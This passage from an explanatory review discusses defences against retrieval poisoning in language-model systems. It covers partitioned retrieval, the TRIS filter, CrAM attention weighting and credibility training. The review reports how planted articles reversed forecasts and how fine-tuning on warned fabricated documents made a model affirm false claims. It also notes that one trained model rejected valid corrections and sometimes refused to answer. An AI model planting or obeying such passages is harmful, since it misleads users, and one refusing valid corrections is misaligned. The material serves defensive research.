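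Suppose five groups forecast a share price. Without planted passages, they forecast rises of 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.5% and 1.9%. An attacker wants the system to predict a fall, and any group that reads a planted passage forecasts −10%. The table shows the worst case, in which the planted passages reach the groups with the highest forecasts.

| Groups reached | Forecasts in order (%) | Median (%) | Mean (%) |
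|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | −10, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −10, −10, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 | −10, −10, −10, 0.8, 1.0 | −10 | −5.6 |

One bad forecast moves the median by at most one place in the order, from 1.2% to 1.0%, whether that forecast is −10% or −1,000%. It can move the mean by any amount. With two bad groups, the median is still one of the honest forecasts, but with three, the attacker controls the majority and so the answer.

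Even with one bad group, the guarantee limits only the size of the change, not its direction. If the three middle forecasts had been −0.1%, 0.1% and 0.3%, a shift of one place down would have turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall. One bad group can also overturn a close vote, such as three to two, though not a vote of four to one.

The guarantee also requires a false claim to stay in one group. Zhang and Stadie divided their news archive into eight groups by passage identification number, which in effect scatters the passages at random. Copies of one story then tend to land in different groups, and the system counts them as separate votes. It thus treats repetition as confirmation, as models do when they read the copies together. Keeping all copies in one group, as Liu and colleagues proposed for search results, would help only where software can recognize them.

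When the researchers put the invented article in all eight runs of an undivided system, 82% of opposing forecasts reversed, compared with 14% when they confined it to one part of a divided system. This difference overstates the practical gain from dividing the system, because an ordinary search often misses the article. When both systems ran their own searches, the rates on a set of stock questions were 20% for the undivided system and 15% for the divided one.

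Partitioning keeps any single passage from moving the median far, even a good one. The first true report of a fine or a resignation may appear in only one article, and the median will then mostly reflect the groups without that article. In the forecasting study, partitioning cut the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third.

Some questions also need facts from several documents, which the system may have put in different groups. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on a set of such questions, requiring a majority of the separate answers to agree. The attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. The researchers treat this as an extreme setting and draw no conclusion about the method from it. Still, the result shows that a low attack success rate means little unless accuracy is reported too.

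Only someone who controls the archive can divide it in advance, so a system that searches the open web can't do this. It could divide its search results instead, but that helps less if planted documents fill the results, as they did in the PoisonedRAG experiments, because nearly every group would then contain some.

### The cost of using both

Zhang and Stadie then ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. For each final forecast, the system searched eight times, judged forty passages one by one and made eight forecasts, which took 48 model calls instead of one. The table shows what each defence did when there was no attack. A "decision" is whether the forecast is up, down or too small to act on.

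| Defence | Decisions changed (%) | Changed by simply running the undefended system again (%) | Genuine passages deleted (%) | Model calls per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 27 | 18 | 34 | 6 |
| Partitioned retrieval | 21 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 29 | 9 | 39 | 48 |

The middle column matters because a model's forecasts vary from run to run. This variation could account for about two-thirds of the changes under the filter alone, but less than a third of those under the combined defence. With the combined defence, the share of forecasts too small to act on also rose from 62% to 76%.

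In return, a single invented article reversed only 11% of opposing forecasts, about what chance would produce. Larger attacks still succeeded.

It is unclear how much the changed decisions harmed the user. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on its own, but the stock forecasts were no better than chance even without a defence, so there was little accuracy to lose. Discarding two-fifths of the news should reduce accuracy more on questions where the news helps a model forecast, but these experiments can't show how much more.

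### Three cheaper checks

Bin Munir and colleagues' system, TRIS, is meant to avoid most of this computation by looking for signs that someone wrote a document in order to get it retrieved. It applies up to three checks to fifty retrieved passages.

The clustering check uses a different model from the one used for the search to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sorts the passages into three clusters by similarity and keeps the largest, or keeps everything if no cluster has a clear majority. A wording check then deletes any passage whose first twenty tokens largely repeat the question, as happens in simple planted texts.

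For the consistency check, a language model answers the question without any documents, summarizes the relevant claim in each passage, and compares the claim with its answer. It deletes a passage only if the claim strongly contradicts that answer and there is no evidence of a legitimate update. If the comparison is inconclusive, the passage stays. By default, TRIS uses this check only where the other two give different results, which keeps the added time to about 12 milliseconds per question.

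TRIS reduced the attack's success rate on the three question sets from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. Accuracy under attack recovered to within 2, 16 and 6 points of its level with no attack and no defence.

Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the 16-point shortfall on questions that need several documents to the consistency check deleting useful passages. But the attack still succeeded on 14% of those questions, which could account for much of the gap. Accuracy under attack reflects both the planted texts the filter missed and the good texts it deleted. Separating the two effects requires running the filter on a collection with no planted texts, as Zhang and Stadie did with their filter.

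None of the three checks takes the source's reliability into account. The clustering check favours passages that resemble most of the others, which may all repeat a common mistake. The wording check could delete a legitimate page that opens with the reader's question, as many help pages do. The consistency check compares passages with the model's memory, so a true correction survives only if the model classifies it as an update. Gemini 3's rejection of genuine news articles suggests that models sometimes fail to do this.

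A stricter setting uses the consistency check throughout. Against an attacker who anticipated the wording check, it cut the attack's success rate on one question set from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points, but it also added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

### Weighting passages inside the model

A filter either keeps a passage or deletes it, but under Bayes' rule a source that is right 60% of the time should still move the answer a little. *CrAM* (2024) was an early attempt to build this kind of partial weighting into the model's internal calculations without changing its parameters.

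As a model processes each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each. CrAM multiplies the weights on a document's tokens by a credibility score for that document, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It does this only in the parts of the model that most affect whether false documents change the answer. If two documents would each receive half of the attention and their scores are 1 and 0.1, the products are 0.5 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.91 and 0.09.

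The weaker document keeps some influence, so its useful details aren't necessarily lost. But attention is only loosely related to evidential strength. A document with a tenth of the attention can still determine the answer if nothing contradicts it, and ten copies of a weak document could regain most of the attention that one copy lost. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the leading closed models don't have.

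Most importantly, CrAM needs credibility scores from an outside source. If a language model supplies them, its errors carry over into the weights. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models' ratings of news sites were only moderately accurate.

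## Can models be trained to use credibility?

Unlike prompts and filters, training changes a model's parameters, so it might teach a model to give more weight to sources it already recognizes as better, which models often fail to do. Researchers have trained models to follow credibility labels, ignore repetition, imitate an ideal reasoner and accept only valid corrections. All of these methods changed how models behave, but few of the tests required a model to judge a source it hadn't seen before.

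### Documents with credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models made poor use of credibility labels placed in the prompt. Their remedy, credibility-aware generation, trains a model on questions whose documents are labelled high, medium or low. They built the training examples in three steps:

1. A search component scores how well each document or sentence matches the question, and this score determines the label.
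2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation of the answer that refers to the labels.
3. The model in training learns to write this explanation from the question and the labelled documents alone.

The main text of the paper gives the number of examples as about 15,000, although the data sets in its appendix add up to 27,440. The objective is the usual one for fine-tuning:

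loss = −Σ log P(next token of the explanation | question, labelled documents, earlier tokens)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the explanation. The loss has no term for credibility, so the model learns to use the labels only because the explanations use them.

These training labels measure relevance, which is a poor substitute for reliability. A planted document written to match the question would get a high label. So the training can teach a model to follow labels, but not to judge which documents deserve high ones.

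Pan and colleagues considered source reliability only in the tests. They rated relevance and source reliability from 1 (low) to 3 (high), lowered the relevance rating for outdated documents, and used the lower of the two ratings as the label. So a highly relevant article from an unreliable source gets a low label.

One test used 480 multiple-choice news questions. Each came with a genuine article and fake ones, written by language models, that supported a wrong option. The table shows accuracy when three-quarters of the articles were fake. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on the same questions without labels or explanations.

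| Model | Correct without labels (%) | Correct with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, credibility training | | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B, credibility training | | 61.3 |

With labels in the prompt, credibility training raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 22.9 points, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 17.0 of them. Mistral-7B gained more, but there was no ordinary fine-tuning control for that model. Even the best score is low for a test in which the labels nearly reveal the answer, since every fake article came from a source rated unreliable.

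For the same reason, the test covers only one of the two errors. It doesn't measure whether a trained model would question a false article with a high label, or still learn something from a true article with a low one. Accuracy also depends heavily on the labels. On a set of questions that require several documents, the trained Llama-2-7B answered 34.0% correctly with labels from the search component and 62.6% with labels that marked exactly the passages containing the evidence. Supplying the second kind of label requires already knowing where the answer is.

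In practice, someone else has to provide the reliability labels. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes giving each type of source a reliability score and multiplying it by the document's relevance score before ranking. If forums had a reliability of 0.5 and journals 0.9, a forum post with a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.45 and rank below a journal article with a relevance of 0.6, which would score 0.54. The method was designed for collections whose metadata identify the weak sources. It would distinguish a registry from a social media account, but it would give careful and careless news sites the same reliability score, and models mostly miss the difference between those sites.

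### The same answer with and without a copy

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition without labels by using the model's own answers as the training target. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B: a teacher, which stayed fixed, and a student, which learned to give the teacher's answer even when one of the two conflicting tables appeared twice.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives answer A a probability of p and the student gives it q, then

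KL(teacher ‖ student) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The loss combines two such comparisons:

loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher without copy ‖ student without copy) + 0.8 × KL(teacher without copy ‖ student with copy)

The second term, which has most of the weight, penalizes the student for changing its answer because of the copy. Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.60. The student agrees when the table for B appears once, but lowers its probability for A to 0.30 when the table appears twice. The divergence is then 0.19, compared with about 0.005 if the probability drops only to 0.55.

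The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. Without it, the student could offset the effect of repetition by changing its answers to every prompt, including those with no copy. After the main training, the researchers ran 200 more steps on this term alone to restore the original preferences.

The researchers trained the model on 1,500 pairs of tables attributed to newspapers and individuals, and tested it on other invented facts attributed to government agencies and social media users. In these tests, they also prompted the trained model to consider credibility. The results are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

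| Comparison | Effect of repetition before | Effect of repetition after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79% in the first comparison and 78% in the second. The headline claim that the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences comes from the first comparison, where the preference for government sources weakened. In the second, that preference grew to more than 2.5 times its original size. This increase departs from the teacher, though readers who trust governments more than strangers may welcome it. The added prompt may have caused part of the increase.

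The experiment can't show whether the student would still give credit to a second, independent report, because the training data contained only exact copies and no test included a source that had checked the fact separately and reported it in its own words. The student also inherits the teacher's source preferences, so the method makes a model more consistent without making it better at judging sources.

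### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to update their estimates from evidence. In their main task, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then is told which flight the user wanted. After five rounds, it should be able to estimate well how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

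With only 624 possible users, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with all of them equally likely, and each time the user chooses a flight, it drops the possible users who would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight that looks best given those who remain.

The researchers fine-tuned models to predict an assistant's recommendations in written conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the recommendations came from an "oracle" that knew the user's preferences and was always right. In the other, they came from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, especially in early rounds. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's accuracy after the fifth round.

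| Task | Before training (%) | Trained on the oracle (%) | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

Educated guesses teach a model more than correct answers do. Suppose a user has chosen a flight that was both the cheapest and the shortest, and must next choose between a cheap slow flight and an expensive fast one. The earlier choice doesn't settle which the user will prefer. The oracle's recommendation depends on something the model can't see, while the Bayesian Assistant's depends only on the evidence in the conversation, so a model can learn the connection. Mistakes alone don't help. A model trained with an oracle that recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time reached only 45%.

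The training used only flights, so the gains on hotels and shopping show that the learning transferred. The shopping task used real product descriptions, for which nobody had worked out an ideal reasoner. A model trained directly on shopping still did better, at 84%.

The experiment tested the strength of evidence more directly than the reliability of its source. A choice between two flights that differ only in price is more informative about the user than a choice between flights that differ in every respect. The original Gemma gained no more from the more informative choices than from the others, but both trained versions did, and the Bayesian version gained the most. As the choices became more informative, the accuracy of both trained versions eventually stopped rising, but the Bayesian version reached its limit later and at a higher level.

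Qiu and colleagues also had the simulated users sometimes choose a flight they didn't prefer. When the users did this 10% to 60% of the time, the Bayesian-trained model did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which assumes users never make such mistakes. But the model had only one source, and the prompt didn't include how often that source was wrong, so the model could have coped with the errors without being able to tell a reliable source from an unreliable one.

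*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study that examined the same models internally. The Bayesian-trained Gemma made the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained one did so 69% of the time. One random choice by the user did not significantly change either model's score, but three lowered both.

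The researchers then used linear probes to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its activations. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations were about as good as its estimates allowed, but the oracle-trained model didn't use all the information in its estimates. Copying the Bayesian-trained model's estimates into the oracle-trained model improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-trained model's, so the two models also differ in how they turn an estimate into a choice.

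Tsvilodub and colleagues show that training can narrow the gap between what a model represents and what it does, at least for a traveller's preferences. This is relevant to the models that could name the observer with the better track record but then didn't use that information.

### Resisting and accepting persuasion

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on both errors at once. They had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, some more willing to give way than others, so that each debate branched into a tree. Every reply then received a score:

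score = 1 if the reply's answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all replies that follow from it

A reply earns credit for being right and for leading the debate towards the right answer later. Training on a pair of alternative replies raises the probability of the higher-scoring one relative to the other. In persuasion-balanced training, half the pairs reward keeping a right answer and half reward giving up a wrong one. The researchers also trained versions on only one kind of pair.

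The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which an opponent argues only for false claims.

| Training | Kept a right answer (%) | Accepted a valid correction (%) | Adopted false claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 85.8 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 22.7 |

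Training only to resist scored best in the last column, but the resulting model rejected most valid corrections and in some runs refused to answer at all. Balanced training improved both kinds of response in this model and in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In Mistral-7B, it raised the share of right answers kept from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered the share of corrections accepted from 65.6% to 59.2%.

The trained models seem to decide based on plausibility. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96% accuracy when the trained Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, and the only factors that mattered were the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

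In Bayesian terms, the method teaches a model to make better use of its prior. That works for trivia because the model often partly knows the answer. It should help much less with news from after the training cutoff, where a true report and an invented one may seem equally plausible. The other speaker's reliability never varied in the debates, so the model had no chance to learn to take it into account.

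Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to use sources by rewarding correct verdicts, but it could also teach a shortcut. If reputable outlets are right in 95% of the training cases, an agent that judges claims only by the outlet's name will get nearly all the reward. It would then accept a fake video that carries a real magazine's name. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) addresses such shortcuts in fact-checking agents.

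### Learning from training text which sources are reliable

The methods described so far change how a model treats text in its prompt. A model also learns facts from its training text, and ideally it would learn more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous forum. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether ordinary training can produce this difference.

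Researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. One tag always introduced true definitions, so the answers to separate training questions about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Another tag always introduced false definitions, so the answers never fitted the person named.

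In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. They then asked about the new aliases without showing the definitions again. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned the difference from how useful each had been in the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source without any special training procedure.

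The reliable tag's advantage over the unreliable one was small but consistent over 20 runs. It grew as the tags became a better guide to the truth, and it was larger in bigger models. However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one.

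### Warnings that stop working in training

A 2026 study of what its researchers call "negation neglect" had much less encouraging results. They wrote documents around six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was fabricated, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a large recent model, on the documents with these warnings. The table shows how often the model affirmed each claim across 50 questions.

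| What the model had seen | Claims affirmed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3 |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6 |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4 |

The second and third rows use the same documents. When the documents are in the prompt, the model can take the warning into account as it writes its answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to predict the text, including the sentences about Sheeran's victory. When somebody later asks who won the race, the warning is no longer in the prompt, and the trained parameters make "Ed Sheeran" a likely answer. The 88.6% therefore isn't evidence that models ignore warnings in documents that users paste in or search tools return.

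Other qualifications also failed. A smaller Qwen model affirmed claims more than 97% of the time after training on documents that called them fictional or gave them a 3% chance of being true. When documents also named the real winner, the large model's rate fell to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in Sheeran "did not win", worked best, reducing belief to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

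A further experiment suggests why models end up believing the claims. The researchers trained a model on the marked documents together with answers to 150 questions about the claim. None of the answers affirmed it. The model learned to predict the documents just as well while denying the claim. But when the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the belief soon came back. A model can therefore store the claim as false, but ordinary training moves it back towards storing the claim as true.

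These results conflict less with implicit meta-learning than they seem to. Learning what the random tags meant helped the model predict the answers to other questions in its training data, whereas the warnings about Sheeran had no such use. Both studies also found that marking text as unreliable had some effect. The warnings reduced belief by 3.8 points. The negation study concludes that if models learn during pre-training to tell reliable text from unreliable text, the ability is either weaker than expected or doesn't extend to warnings like these.

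It is unclear how far negation neglect applies to pre-training, where a claim usually appears in many kinds of document. Models identify Harry Potter as fictional, but their training data also includes many texts that treat him as a character in a book. A company that fine-tunes a model on its archive of debunked rumours may teach it that the rumours are true, and would do better to rewrite the sentences or supply the archive with the question.

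### Would the training work for new sources?

The table compares the five training methods. Negation neglect isn't included because it is a failure of training and not a method.

| Method | Where credibility comes from | Errors tested | Sources not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility-aware generation | A label on each document | Accepting false articles with low labels | Tested only with a label supplied |
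| Training against repetition | The model's original preferences | Counting a copy as further evidence | Worked for two new types of source |
| Bayesian teaching | An ideal reasoner's use of a user's choices | Neither in isolation; overall accuracy | New tasks, but no comparison of sources |
| Persuasion-balanced training | The model's own view of each answer | Both | New questions; reliability not varied |
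| Implicit meta-learning | A tag's past accuracy | Learning less from an unreliable tag | An unknown tag sometimes beat the reliable one |

Persuasion-balanced training has the best test of the two errors, but it doesn't use the source. The methods that use sources or labels were tested mostly on whether they reduce the influence of bad evidence. None of the five methods has been shown to reduce a model's reliance on unfamiliar poor sources without also reducing its reliance on unfamiliar good ones. The trained models were also small or are now several generations old.

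Bayesian teaching could be adapted to fill this gap. Witnesses with stated accuracy rates of, say, 55%, 75% and 95% could replace the flight user, and the model could learn from the estimates of a program that applies Bayes' rule to their reports. These examples would be easy to produce because the program can calculate every correct answer. The test would need new witnesses, subjects and levels of reliability. The less reliable witness would also need to be right sometimes, so that a model couldn't pass by always siding with the more reliable one. This training would still leave the harder problem of estimating a track record that nobody has stated, which a model faces with nearly every web page it finds.
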